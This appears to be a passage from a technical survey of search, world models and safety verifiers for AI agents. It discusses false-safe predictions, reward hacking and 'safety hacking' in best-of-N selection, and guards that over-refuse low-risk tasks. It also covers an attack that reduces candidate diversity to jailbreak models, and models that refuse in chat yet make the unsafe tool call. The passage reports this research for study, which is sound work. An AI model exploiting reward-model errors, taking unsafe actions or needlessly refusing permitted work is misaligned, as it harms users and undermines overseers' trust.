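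These results are good, but they provide little evidence about search because the agent proposed only one candidate per attempt. The improvement came from feedback and drawing new candidates rather than from comparing several possible futures. The averages also provide less evidence about delayed harm than they appear to, because Chen and colleagues classify every WASP attack as a short-term risk.

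The evidence on delayed harm comes from 44 of the OS-Harm tasks. The plain agent and HarmonyGuard each followed the policies in 41 of them, and SafePred did so in all 44. With the general safety prompt, the agent also followed the policies in all 44 but completed only one task. The plain agent completed 10, and the other results imply that SafePred completed 11, or 25.0%. The paper gives SafePred's success rate on these tasks as 35.0%, but that repeats the figure for all 100 tasks.

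Removing the long-term prediction brought back three violations and reduced the number of completed tasks by one. This is what one would expect if the prediction helps, but three tasks are very few. Without the explanations of what was wrong, the agent still followed the policies every time but completed only seven tasks.

Prediction also made little difference when each system labeled recorded WASP actions as safe or unsafe. SafePred was right 90.6% of the time and HarmonyGuard 89.5%. Much of SafePred's lead in completed tasks therefore probably came from better advice and revised plans. One of its policies requires every action to serve the user's goal, so SafePred also interrupts harmless mistakes, such as repeatedly opening the same bookmark dialog.

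SafePred roughly tripled the plain agent's average latency on OS-Harm and nearly doubled its token use. HarmonyGuard was just as slow. Chen and colleagues also fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter world model on larger models' predictions. With this model, the agent followed the policies in 94% of OS-Harm tasks and completed 23%. The training examples also came from OS-Harm, so performance on unfamiliar tasks could be worse.

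### Rehearsing a whole task with read-only access

A world model that works only from a summary of the screen has to guess whatever the summary omits. *Agentic World Modeling for Agent Test-Time Scaling Without Environment Replica* (Li, Inan and colleagues, 2026) lets the world model read files, list records and make approved queries in the real environment without changing anything.

Suppose the disk-space agent is considering deleting "old_runs". The simulator could read the list of scheduled jobs, find one that mentions the folder, open that job's settings and predict that the deletion would make tonight's run fail. The agent would learn this before deleting the folder. The simulator can also run short Python programs to compute exact results, such as the contents of a document after an edit, instead of writing them from memory.

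Looking things up one at a time helps because each result can determine what to read next. Li and colleagues analyse a case where the simulator must follow $D$ links to find the decisive fact, and each link could lead to any of $K$ places. A simulator that follows the links needs at most $D + 1$ reads. One that must choose all its reads in advance has to read a large share of the $K^D$ possible locations to predict reliably. With three links and ten possibilities at each, the first simulator needs at most four reads, while the second needs to read most of the thousand locations. This is a worst case, and the two approaches do equally well when the simulator can easily tell from the start what to read.

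The agent searches by writing $N$ complete trajectories, or rollouts, using the simulator's predicted observations in place of real ones. The simulator scores the finished rollouts, and the agent executes only the best one in the real environment. Li and colleagues tested this on customer-service tasks (τ-bench), tasks in simulated apps (AppWorld) and office work (OfficeBench). The table shows how often the chosen trajectory completed the task in the real environment. The last column shows the upper limit they measured by running the rollouts in the real test environment, which is possible only because a benchmark can be reset.

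| Agent's model and benchmark | 1 rollout | 4 rollouts | 16 rollouts | 16 in real environment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, τ-bench | 52.4% | 72.0% | 78.7% | 94.5% |
| GPT-5.4, AppWorld | 52.3% | 59.5% | 65.3% | 93.7% |
| GPT-5.4, OfficeBench | 44.3% | 50.0% | 52.7% | 62.3% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, τ-bench | 64.0% | 73.8% | 78.7% | 81.1% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, AppWorld | 24.6% | 32.0% | 45.3% | 81.4% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, OfficeBench | 46.7% | 56.7% | 61.7% | 69.3% |

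More rollouts helped in every case, but results with the simulator were sometimes much worse than in the real environment, so a faithful copy of the environment is still preferable where one exists. Having the simulator predict each step four times and combine the answers closed part of the gap, raising Qwen's success rate on AppWorld with 16 rollouts from 45.3% to 69.4%.

The simulator's look-ups also raised the agent's success rate. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro and 16 rollouts, the agent completed 89.5% of retail tasks when the simulator could make look-ups, compared with 19.3% when it had to predict everything from a fixed prompt. On the hardest AppWorld tasks, GPT-5.4 succeeded 53.9% of the time when the simulator could use the result of each look-up to choose the next, compared with 38.0% when it had to choose them all beforehand.

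All of these figures measure task success, not safety. A simulator can be accurate enough to help select a trajectory that completes the task, yet fail to predict a rare but serious side effect. With Qwen, the simulator predicted the next observation correctly 82.2% of the time on OfficeBench but only 41.1% on AppWorld, even with the true history at every step. In a real rollout, it has to build on its own earlier predictions, so errors can accumulate.

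Read-only access also can't reveal facts that nobody has recorded, such as how a client will react to an email. And the chosen trajectory may still include a deletion that the agent can't undo. It would therefore make sense for the agent to compare each real observation with the predicted one, and to stop before an irreversible step if they have diverged.

### Plausible predictions that leave out the danger

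An accurate prediction can still lead to the wrong decision. Hu, Cristea and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Plausible Prediction*, describe an agent about to install a software update from an unverified third-party site. The world model predicts that the update will install successfully, which may well be true. But the prediction omits the fact that the source is unverified, so a system that relies on it approves the installation. Hu and colleagues call this a "false-safe future".

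The danger in this example is visible on the page before the agent acts, so even a model that predicts web pages very well could leave it out when describing what the action will change.

Their benchmark, SafeWebWorld, measures this with 3,000 test cases. In each, a model receives a task, a safety policy, a web page and a proposed action. It predicts the result, names the evidence that matters for safety, and decides whether to execute the action, ask the user or block it. Human reviewers working with AI assistance checked ten open models' predictions on the same 300 cases and judged 86.1% of these 3,000 predictions plausible. On the 240 cases where the agent should have asked or stopped, the models' evidence statements contained only 23 to 38% of the words in the reference evidence. The models approved 0 to 8.3% of the actions in these cases.

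The evidence score probably understates what the models detected, because a correct paraphrase loses points for using different words. A higher evidence score also did not mean safer decisions. The three WebWorld models, which specialise in predicting web pages, had the highest evidence scores but approved 4.2 to 8.3% of the unsafe actions. Qwen3-14B had a lower evidence score and approved none of them.

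A more direct test changed what the model could use to decide. The table shows the share of unsafe actions approved across the full test set.

| Model | Original context only | Prediction only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.0% | 1.8% | 0.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.0% | 16.0% | 0.8% |

Replacing the context with the model's own prediction made both models less safe, especially Llama. Adding the prediction to the context didn't help either model avoid unsafe approvals, and Llama then recognised only 26% of the cases that called for asking the user, down from 76%. A verifier should therefore keep the original evidence and use the prediction only as a supplement, if at all. SafePred's world model receives the current screen and the policies when it judges an action, which should protect it from the simplest form of this error.

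Larger models made these mistakes too. On the 240 unsafe cases, GPT-5.6 approved 11.3% of actions, Claude Opus 4.8 12.9% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 4.2%. The prompts and settings differed between providers, so the ranking isn't reliable. These models also had the original context, so the errors can't all be due to information lost in the prediction.

Hu and colleagues tested one proposed action at a time, but a search over several candidates could make false-safe predictions more harmful. Suppose a planner gives the third-party installer 9 points for speed and subtracts 5 if the prediction mentions the unverified source. A slower, safe route through the software maker's own site gets 7. The planner picks the safe route if the prediction mentions the source (7 against 4), but picks the installer if it doesn't (9 against 7). If the world model omits the source one time in ten, a search with one such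 installer among its candidates picks it 10% of the time. With five such installers and independent omissions, there is about a 41% chance that at least one prediction omits the source, which leads the search to pick an unsafe installer.

If the omissions all come from the same blind spot, the risk stays closer to 10%, but drawing more candidates won't reduce it. *Towards Safe World Models*, a survey by Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), identifies the same weakness in planning more generally, where optimisation can favour actions whose results the model predicts too optimistically.

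Better prediction alone may not solve the problem. *SeerGuard* (Yu, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) compared three versions of an 8-billion-parameter model on phone tasks: the original, one trained only on how screens change, and one trained on both screen changes and safety. In the first test, the models answered yes-or-no questions about the next screen. In the second, they classified 204 trajectories, half of them unsafe. The false-alarm rates were calculated from the published precision and recall.

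| Model | Next-screen questions right | Unsafe trajectories caught | Safe trajectories flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 70.2% | 63.7% | 27% |
| Trained on screen changes | 71.4% | 51.0% | 21% |
| Trained on screen changes and safety | 76.2% | 79.4% | 40% |

Training the model on screen changes made it slightly better at prediction but noticeably worse at catching danger. Adding safety training reversed this, but the model then flagged two fifths of the safe trajectories as dangerous.

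Yu and colleagues also used the safety-trained model to guard live phone agents. SeerGuard first screens the user's request, then predicts the result of each action. If it judges an action unsafe, it ends the task rather than asking the agent for an alternative. The published scores imply that, with this guard, a Qwen3-VL-8B agent completed 13% of high-risk tasks as instructed, down from 43% without a guard, but refused 17% of low-risk tasks, up from none. With the original model as the guard, the agent completed 14% of high-risk tasks and refused 29% of low-risk ones. In this test, the extra training hardly improved protection and mainly reduced unnecessary refusals.

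Fine-tuning had a different side effect in SafeWebWorld. After Hu and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on the benchmark's examples, the model's evidence score rose from 23% to 88% and it approved almost no unsafe actions. But it asked for clarification in only 0.5% of the cases that required it, down from 74% before training, and usually blocked the action instead.

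## When does more search make the result less safe?

Each extra candidate gives a system another chance to find a safe, useful output, but also a bad one that its verifier overrates. Rejection sampling with independent draws avoids this problem because it stops at the first candidate that passes. But best-of-N can select one badly overrated candidate over any number of good ones. Researchers call the resulting loss of quality over-optimisation or reward hacking.

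### Why the winner tends to be overrated

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares this to the "winner's curse" in auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who overestimated the item's value the most, and so pays too much. Similarly, the candidate with the highest score is often one that the reward model scored too high. Suppose 100 candidates are equally good, and the errors in their scores follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of one point. The top score will be about 2.5 points too high on average, or about 3.2 points with 1,000 candidates.

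The system loses nothing in this example, since all the candidates are equally good. More search does damage only if the candidates with the very highest scores are worse than those just below them. Suppose a reward model ranks candidates correctly except for the top 5%, which are worthless outputs that exploit its flaws. Let $u$ be a candidate's position in the ranking, from 0 to 1, and let its true quality be $u$ up to 0.95 and zero above that. The highest of $N$ independent positions has density $Nu^{N-1}$, so the winner's expected quality is

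$$\int_0^{0.95} u \cdot N u^{N-1}\, du = \frac{N}{N+1} \times 0.95^{N+1}.$$

Suppose a reward model's scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and equal each candidate's true value, except that the top 5% of candidates by score are worthless. If an agent draws n candidates and picks the one with the highest score, the expected true value of its choice is n/(n+1) × 0.95^(n+1). This is 0.45 for a single draw, peaks at 0.62 with four draws, and falls to 0.07 with 50, well below the single draw. If only the top 1% are worthless, the peak comes at nine or ten draws. In this example, a reward model with a fifth as many errors raises the best number of candidates only about two and a half times.

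Khalaf and colleagues prove that, under fairly general conditions, average true quality either moves in one direction as $N$ grows or reverses direction exactly once. If quality peaks, drawing more candidates after that can't raise it again. Their algorithm, HedgeTune, looks for the $N$ at which average quality peaks, using a sample of outputs that have both the ordinary score and a trusted measure of quality, such as a stronger judge's rating.

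HedgeTune can also tune "soft" best-of-N, which picks a candidate at random with probabilities that favour high scores. In one test, the researchers took 60,000 responses to a single prompt and reversed the relation between score and quality for the top 5%. Tuned soft selection gave about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-N once there were around 50 candidates. For safety, the trusted ratings would be hard to get, because a calibration sample of a few thousand outputs may contain none of the rare, dangerous ones that a large search eventually finds.

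### Rare errors that an average hides

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, work out how good the chosen output can be when the system can only draw candidates from a base model and score them. The answer depends on the base model's coverage of good outputs and on the reward model's error. Let $\pi^*$ be a better way of responding that the search tries to match, and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ the base model. They measure coverage by

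$$C = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi^*}\left[\frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right],$$

where a larger $C$ means worse coverage. If good outputs make up 1% of what the base model writes, and $\pi^*$ writes only those in the same proportions, $C$ is 100. The reward model's error $\varepsilon$ is the typical difference between its score $\hat r$ and the true quality $r^*$ on the base model's own outputs:

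$$\varepsilon^2 = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\left[(\hat r(x,y) - r^*(x,y))^2\right].$$

Huang and colleagues prove that no selection method can guarantee a gap in quality from $\pi^*$ smaller than $\tfrac14\sqrt{C}\,\varepsilon$. With $C = 100$ and an error $\varepsilon$ of 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1, this limit is 0.075. More computation doesn't lower it, because neither the samples nor the scores contain the missing information.

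Best-of-N can do much worse than this limit. Leaving out constants and logarithms, its guaranteed gap is

$$\frac{C}{N} + \sqrt{N}\,\varepsilon.$$

The term $C/N$ shrinks as more candidates are drawn, because the system becomes less likely to miss the good outputs. The term $\sqrt{N}\,\varepsilon$ grows because a small average error can include a large error on rare outputs. A reward model with $\varepsilon = 0.03$ could be wrong by 0.3 on 1% of outputs and perfect on the rest, or wrong by 0.95 on one output in a thousand. A search over four candidates is unlikely to find that one output, but a search over a thousand probably will.

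Huang and colleagues show that best-of-N loses about this much in some cases, and that even the best $N$ can't always reach the limit. A developer would also struggle to find the best $N$, since it can vary by prompt.

Their alternative separates the number of draws from how strongly the system favours high scores. It samples from

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x) \cdot \max\left(0, \frac{\hat r(x,y) - \theta}{\beta}\right),$$

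where the algorithm chooses $\theta$ so that the probabilities add up to one, and a larger $\beta$ makes selection more cautious. Best-of-N can make a rare output up to $N$ times as likely as it was under the base model. With scores from 0 to 1, this sampler can make it at most $1 + 1/\beta$ times as likely, however many candidates the system draws.

Suppose one output in a thousand is terrible but gets the highest possible score. Best-of-1,000 returns such an output 63% of the time, while the sampler with $\beta = 0.1$ returns one at most 1.1% of the time. Huang and colleagues call the sampler pessimistic because it allows for the chance that a high score is wrong. Once $N$ is large enough for the sampler to work properly, drawing more samples doesn't weaken its guarantee. With the right $\beta$, the guarantee matches the theoretical limit up to a constant, but that value depends on $C$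 and $\varepsilon$, which the developer usually doesn't know.

Most tests of the idea used mathematics questions. The table shows how much each method changed the accuracy of Phi-3-Mini, a small model, on grade-school problems.

| Reward model | Best-of-8,192 | Pessimistic sampler |
|---|---|---|
| OASST (1.4 billion parameters) | −5.6% | +0.9% |
| Gemma-RM (2 billion) | +4.1% | +5.6% |
| Llama-RM (3 billion) | +12.1% | +12.0% |
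| Armo-RM (7 billion) | +13.1% | +12.4% |

The sampler helped mostly when the reward model was bad and made little difference with the better ones. The comparison with best-of-N somewhat favours the sampler, because Huang and colleagues chose the best $\beta$ for it in each case but fixed the number of candidates for best-of-N.

### Penalising unusual outputs

The pessimistic sampler limits how far selection can move overall from the base model. Yu, Wu and Block (2026) argue in *From Curiosity to Caution* that this is too conservative, and instead lower the scores of individual outputs that look unusual. They train a small network to predict the reward model's internal activations on typical responses. When its prediction is poor, the response is probably unlike anything in the training data, so they subtract a penalty from the response's score.

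With 512 candidates from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, the penalty raised accuracy on grade-school mathematics from 71.5% to 81.1%, slightly above ordinary best-of-N's highest accuracy with any number of candidates. One long, wrong solution had the highest reward of 1,000 candidates, and the penalty moved it to 996th place.

On a set of harder reasoning tasks, plain best-of-512 got 1.7% right. Adding the penalty raised this to 11.0%, but ignoring the reward model and choosing the most typical response got 22.1%, so it may be best not to use a reward model whose scores are this bad.

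Yu, Wu and Block expect the method to carry over to safety but didn't test this. It may not, because a typical action can still be dangerous. If most of an agent's proposals delete "old_runs" without looking inside, deletion is the typical action, and the penalty would count against the unusual proposal to check with the user.

### Unsafe outputs that pass the filter

A hard safety filter may not solve the problem, even though the reward model then ranks only outputs that have passed a safety check. *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto, 2026) shows why by studying a system that applies best-of-N to the outputs a learned filter passes, and abstains if none pass. Safety hacking is the paper's term for when the system returns an unsafe output that passed the filter.

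More search makes an unsafe result more likely when some unsafe outputs get through the filter (contamination) and the ranking favours them over the safe ones (amplification). In the blocked-drain example, the recipe for the toxic mixture had the highest helpfulness score, so it will rank first if the filter misses it. Harmful replies may often score well for helpfulness because they answer the question.

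Suppose that 1% of all draws are unsafe, pass the filter and outscore every safe output. A single such draw is enough to win, so the chance of returning an unsafe output is at least

$$1 - 0.99^N.$$

If one draw in 100 is an unsafe response that the filter accepts and the reward model overrates, the chance of drawing at least one is 1% for one draw, about 10% for ten, 63% for 100 and 99% for 500. A better filter only delays the problem. If it cuts the rate to one draw in 10,000, the risk falls to 1% for 100 draws but is back at 63% for 10,000. Wachi and colleagues prove that this can happen even when the average errors of both the filter and the reward model are arbitrarily small. A filter's accuracy on a test set therefore isn't enough to predict how safe a large search will be.

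Usually some safe outputs also get high scores. Let $\Psi_A(t)$ be the chance that a single draw is safe, passes the filter and scores above $t$, and let $\Psi_B(t)$ be the same for an unsafe draw. The system is sure to return an unsafe output if no safe candidate scores above $t$ and at least one unsafe candidate that passed does. Its risk is therefore at least

$$(1-\Psi_A(t))^N - (1-\Psi_A(t)-\Psi_B(t))^N.$$

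In the 1% example, $\Psi_A$ is zero and $\Psi_B$ is 0.01. More generally, the outcome depends on which group becomes rare faster as scores rise. If safe outputs become rare much faster than unsafe ones, the risk approaches 100% as $N$ grows.

Wachi and colleagues simulated a search in which 39% of draws were safe and passed the filter, 1% were unsafe and passed, and the filter rejected the rest. Safe outputs had a true quality of 0.8 and unsafe ones 0.2, but the ranking scores of unsafe outputs were much noisier, with a standard deviation of 1.0 instead of 0.2. Among the outputs the system returned, 2.3% were unsafe with one draw and 99.96% with 8,192. When they made the noise equally small for both groups without changing the filter, the unsafe share instead fell to zero by 32 draws.

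### The same candidates with two ranking scores

Wachi and colleagues then tested a real model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They drew 256 responses to each of 714 harmful test prompts from three standard benchmarks. Llama Guard 3 filtered the responses, and Beaver, a reward model from the Safe RLHF project, ranked those that passed. A separate classifier then checked whether the top-ranked response was unsafe.

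They later replaced Beaver with another reward model, Skywork, and kept the candidates, the filter's decisions and the safety labels the same. The table shows unsafe results as a share of cases in which the system returned a response.

| Reason for the unsafe result | 1 candidate | 256, ranked by Beaver | 256, ranked by Skywork |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only unsafe candidates passed | 9.1% | 1.6% | 1.6% |
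| An unsafe candidate outscored the safe ones | 0% | 11.7% | 5.3% |
| Total, allowing for rounding | 9.1% | 13.4% | 6.8% |

More search made a safe candidate more likely to be available with both reward models, and the system rarely lacked one among 256. With Beaver, however, the system selected unsafe candidates over safe ones so often that unsafe outputs still increased overall. With Skywork, it did so less than half as often, and search made the system safer than a single draw.

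In this experiment, the choice of reward model alone determined whether more search increased or reduced harm, yet a developer might choose one only for how well it measures helpfulness and leave safety to the filter. One plausible explanation is that Safe RLHF trains separate models for helpfulness and harm, and Beaver, the helpfulness model, may give high scores to responses that comply with harmful requests. The scores are consistent with this explanation. Among responses that passed the filter, unsafe ones were more common at the top of Beaver's range, while safe ones reached higher scores than unsafe ones under Skywork.

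These prompts were all chosen to elicit harm, so the effect may be smaller on ordinary requests, where being helpful rarely means being harmful. The classifier that judged safety also makes mistakes. With Skywork, the risk fell up to 256 candidates, but it may not keep falling beyond that.

With ShieldGemma-2B as the filter and Beaver still doing the ranking, the unsafe share rose from 12.1% to 14.8% as the search grew. This increase is smaller, and its size is somewhat uncertain because the standard errors are 1.0 and 1.3 points. But these figures exclude abstentions, which are a good result for a harmful request and which fell from 14.2% of cases to 1.3%. If we count all cases, unsafe responses rose from roughly 10.4% to 14.6%.

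### Why gentler selection can't clean up the filter's mistakes

Strong selection amplifies the filter's errors, so one remedy is to select less strongly. Wachi and colleagues adapted the pessimistic sampler to do this, applying its weights only to candidates that passed the filter. In the simulation, with $\beta = 1$, the unsafe share stayed between 1.5% and 2.4% as the number of candidates grew to 8,192.

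The weakest form of selection is a random choice among the responses that pass the filter. Its risk equals the contamination rate, so if 9% of the passing responses are unsafe, it returns an unsafe one 9% of the time. Limiting selection keeps the risk close to this rate but can't remove the contamination, because the sampler has no information about which responses the filter passed by mistake.

Let $\kappa$ be the contamination rate, and let $K$ measure how strongly the method concentrates on particular candidates, with $K = 1$ for a random choice. Wachi and colleagues prove that the risk is at most

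$$\kappa + \sqrt{(K-1)\,\kappa\,(1-\kappa)},$$

whatever the number of candidates. In the simulation, $\kappa$ was 2.5% and $K$ could be at most 5, so the guarantee allows a risk of up to 34%. The observed risk was far lower, so the bound is useful mainly as proof that the risk won't climb towards 100%.

Gentle selection can make the result less safe when the ranking score is good. With 256 candidates ranked by Skywork, the pessimistic sampler returned unsafe responses 8.7% of the time, compared with 6.8% for plain best-of-N. The sampler gave up some of the benefit of Skywork's score, which tended to put safe responses first. To get well below the contamination rate, a developer needs a better filter or a ranking score that places harmful responses lower. It would make sense to test a reward model on the filter's known misses before using it for ranking, especially to see which ones it ranks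 highest.

The theory assumes that the system draws its candidates independently and then filters and ranks them once. It also applies to whole trajectories if the agent samples each one independently from a fixed policy. It doesn't cover beam search, tree search or an agent that revises its proposals after feedback from a verifier. Wachi and colleagues have no evidence yet on such methods, but suspect that they could amplify errors more because they repeatedly steer towards high scores.

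### Repeated choices by a robot

*Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking* (Khattar, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives some evidence about choosing repeatedly during a task. Its experiment used a model that turns camera images and instructions into movements of a simulated robot arm. At each decision, the model proposed up to 75 short movements. A verifier predicted the result of each one in a physics simulator and scored it for safety and progress. The system briefly executed the highest-scoring movement before choosing again.

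The researchers then put errors into the verifier's simulator. In one version, object positions were off by around 10 centimetres. In two others, the simulated arm responded too weakly or too strongly to commands. The table shows results for 60 tasks that required the robot to avoid obstacles and human hands or to grasp objects safely.

| | Task completed safely | Safety constraint violated |
|---|---|---|
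| One candidate | 43.8% | 10.3% |
| 75 candidates, faulty verifiers | 47.0% | 9.1% |
| 75 candidates, perfect verifier | 49.8% | 4.5% |

On average, search with a faulty verifier was still slightly safer than no search, though most of the possible safety benefit was gone. But on the hardest tasks involving people, when the simulated arm was too responsive, raising the number of candidates from 30 to 75 increased violations from 10% to 18% (from 5 to 9 runs out of 50). Chance may explain part of this increase, because the number of runs is small and the researchers picked this group because it showed the problem.

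A violation can happen because the verifier predicts it but gives more weight to progress, or because the verifier doesn't predict it. A hard filter prevents only the predicted violations. To isolate the unpredicted ones, Khattar and colleagues replayed saved decisions from 40 of the tasks with the misjudged positions, allowing only movements the verifier predicted to be safe. The system still chose an unsafe movement in 95 decisions when it had five candidates, and in 161 when it had 75. Some of this increase may come from decisions where none of the first five candidates passed the filter, since the researchers left those out of the five-candidate count.

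Soft selection also helped here. With 75 candidates, it cut violations from 7.8% to 5.2% when the simulated arm was too weak, and from 9.5% to 7.2% when it was too strong. These figures are for well-chosen settings, and no single setting was best for every kind of error. Khattar and colleagues also tried recalculating how much weight to give safety and progress. This helped a lot on the hardest tasks involving people but made results worse overall when the simulated arm was too weak.

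### When the candidates are all alike

Search also gives little protection if the candidates hardly differ. Suppose half of a model's replies to some request are unsafe, and the verifier is perfect. With eight independent draws, the chance that all of them are unsafe is 0.4%. If the eight replies are near copies of one another, the chance is still about 50%, and the extra draws use more compute without giving the verifier meaningfully different replies to choose from.

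*Less Diverse, Less Safe* (Nahin, Askari and colleagues, 2025) tested whether an attacker can make search less safe by reducing the diversity of a model's candidates. The study used prompts that make the candidates more alike while steering them towards compliance with a harmful request. Against Gemma3-27B with best-of-eight, these prompts succeeded 92.6% of the time, compared with 74.9% for the strongest existing attack they tried. Against Monte Carlo tree search, which builds an answer by exploring several branches, the figures were 98.9% and 90.4%.

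Drawing more candidates did little to stop the attack. Using a different reward model helped more, cutting the attack's success rate against Llama-3.1-8B with best-of-eight sampling from 46.5% to 27%.

The results show that search is not a reliable defence against such prompts, but they don't establish that low variety caused the harm. The attack made the candidates less varied and also made the model more willing to comply. Eight replies that all comply are more alike than a mixture of compliance and refusal, so the loss of variety may partly be a result of the attack's success. Eight refusals would also be very similar, but safe. Nahin and colleagues found that attacks succeeded more often when the candidates were less varied, but separating the effect of variety from that of willingness to comply would require changing the variety while keeping the average share of unsafe replies the same.

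Fine-tuning can also reduce the variety of a model's answers without an attacker. *Assessing Diversity Collapse in Reasoning* describes models that became more likely to answer correctly on a single try during fine-tuning, but less likely to produce at least one correct answer in several tries. The models increasingly followed one line of reasoning to one answer, and later reinforcement learning didn't restore the variety. If the same happened to an agent, its first proposal might improve while its alternatives became less useful to a verifier.

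A system can try to restore variety by changing the conditions for each draw. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effect of Sampling Diversity in Scaling LLM Inference*, found that meaningful changes increase the gains from search, though the size of the increase depends on the task. For the disk-space agent, one draw might ask for the fastest way to free space and another for a way that deletes nothing. The verifier would then have an alternative to consider instead of eight versions of the same deletion.

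## What does fine-tuning do for safety, and how is it related to search?

If search and fine-tuning use the same reward model, they change behaviour in similar ways. Fine-tuning can also teach a model to do things it almost never did before. But nothing checks the fine-tuned model's individual outputs unless someone adds a verifier.

### A shared target

RLHF usually maximises the objective that Chittepu and colleagues started from, without their cap on harm:

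$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(x,y)] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}),$$

where $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the model before this training. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, give the known solution:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

Training therefore aims to multiply each output's probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward.

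Suppose the disk-space agent deletes "old_runs" 60% of the time, lists its contents 30% of the time and asks the user 10% of the time, and a reward model scores these actions 0, 2 and 1.

| | Delete | List | Ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| Training target, β = 1 | 19% | 72% | 9% |
| Best-of-four | 13% | 76% | 11% |

Best-of-four deletes the folder only if all four draws are deletions, which happens 13% of the time. Training with $\beta = 1$ is meant to give a similar result with only one draw.

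Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues (2024), in *BOND*, work out the exact relation. Let $u$ be the share of the original model's outputs that score lower than $y$. If the model rarely produces the same output twice, best-of-N multiplies the probability of $y$ by

$$N u^{N-1}.$$

Apart from the constant $N$, this is $e^{r/\beta}$ with $r = \log u$ and $\beta = 1/(N-1)$, so drawing more candidates is like lowering the KL penalty. With 16 candidates, the very best outputs become 16 times as likely, an output at the 90th percentile about 3.3 times as likely, and a median output about 2,000 times less likely.

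This version of the reward depends only on an output's rank. Ordinary RLHF also uses the size of the score, so with $\beta = 0.1$, overrating an output by one point multiplies its weight by about 22,000. Best-of-$N$ can multiply an output's weight by at most $N$, or 16 for best-of-16. Sessa and colleagues conjecture that using ranks makes reward hacking harder, although this limit rises with every extra candidate.

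For ordinary rewards the match is only approximate. *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (2024) proves that best-of-N comes close to the training target as outputs get longer, under simplifying assumptions about the model. *Sample, Don't Search* (2025) points out that best-of-N also has no fixed endpoint, because each increase in $N$ pushes further towards the top score. Soft best-of-N, by contrast, converges to the exponential target as the number of candidates grows, according to *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025).

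### How far each method moves the model

Researchers usually measure the change in a model by its KL divergence from the original, partly because a small divergence suggests that the model has kept its general abilities. For best-of-N, the standard formula is

$$\log N - \frac{N-1}{N}.$$

This gives about 1.84 nats (the unit for natural logarithms) for 16 candidates and 5.9 for 1,000. Beirami and colleagues proved that the formula is only an upper bound, although many papers had treated it as exact. In their counterexample, a model has two equally likely outputs, one good and one bad. The divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats, however many candidates the system draws, while the formula's value grows without limit.

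The formula is nearly exact when the $N$ draws are unlikely to include repeats, as with long texts. It is less accurate for an agent choosing among a few commands, which is closer to the counterexample. In the disk-space example, best-of-four gives a divergence of 0.52 nats, compared with 0.64 by the formula, and no number of candidates can raise it above 1.2. Even a small divergence can mean a large change in safety. In the two-output model, a change of 0.69 nats reduces bad outputs from half of all outputs to almost none.

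An early study of how the two methods over-optimise is Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used models from the GPT-3 series and let a large "gold" reward model stand in for human judgement. They trained smaller reward models on its preferences, optimised against those, and measured the gold score as they went. It rose at first and later fell. With $d = \sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}}$ and constants fitted separately for each method, the gold score followed

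$$R_{\text{best-of-}N} = d\,(a_1 - b_1 d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d\,(a_2 - b_2 \log d).$$

Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-N, both to improve the gold score and to damage it. Gao and colleagues concluded that KL divergence is a poor way to compare how hard different methods optimise, so this difference doesn't show that reinforcement learning is safer. At equal scores from the small reward model, the two methods looked much more alike, and reinforcement learning eventually reached a somewhat higher gold score. In this set-up, a KL penalty worked like stopping training early, but Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on the settings.

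Later work found the same rise and fall in DPO and similar methods, which have no separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that Gao and colleagues' curve for reinforcement learning fits these methods well.

Gao and colleagues had no clean rule for the effect of more preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive one from a simplified model. With $M$ human comparisons and a KL budget of $K$, the possible gain in true reward grows roughly as

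$$\sqrt{\min(\log M, K)}.$$

Once $K$ passes $\log M$, the data can't support any further gain, and more optimisation mainly risks exploiting the reward model's errors. Tests of this used reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, and a 70-billion-parameter model as the gold standard. The highest gold score that best-of-N reached grew in line with $\sqrt{\log M}$, which rises by only 40% when the number of comparisons goes from 600 to 300,000.

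Aouad and colleagues found the same pattern when they reweighted stored responses by $e^{r/\beta}$, which imitates ideal reinforcement learning. They didn't train a model this way, so real training may behave differently. But the result suggests a developer with a weak reward model can't solve the problem by switching from search to training.

### What training can add

If the disk-space agent asks the user in only one draw in 1,000, best-of-16 has a 1.6% chance of including the question among its candidates. The system would need about 700 draws for an even chance, every time the situation came up. Fine-tuning can make asking the usual response. By the exponential formula, a reward advantage of $7\beta$ over every alternative raises the probability of asking from 0.1% to about half. Reinforcement learning has to sample the question before it can reward it, so demonstrations are a more direct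 way to teach a behaviour this rare.

A trained habit can also carry over to prompts the developers never wrote, and the finished model needs no verifier to apply it. However, safety training in chat carries over poorly to actions. *Behavior Beyond Text* (2026) compared five models' refusals in chat with their tool calls on 2,304 prompts. Models often refused in text but made the unsafe call anyway. In the worst case, a model did this for 66% of the requests it had refused in chat. In four of the models, the internal signal behind refusals was weaker when selecting an action.

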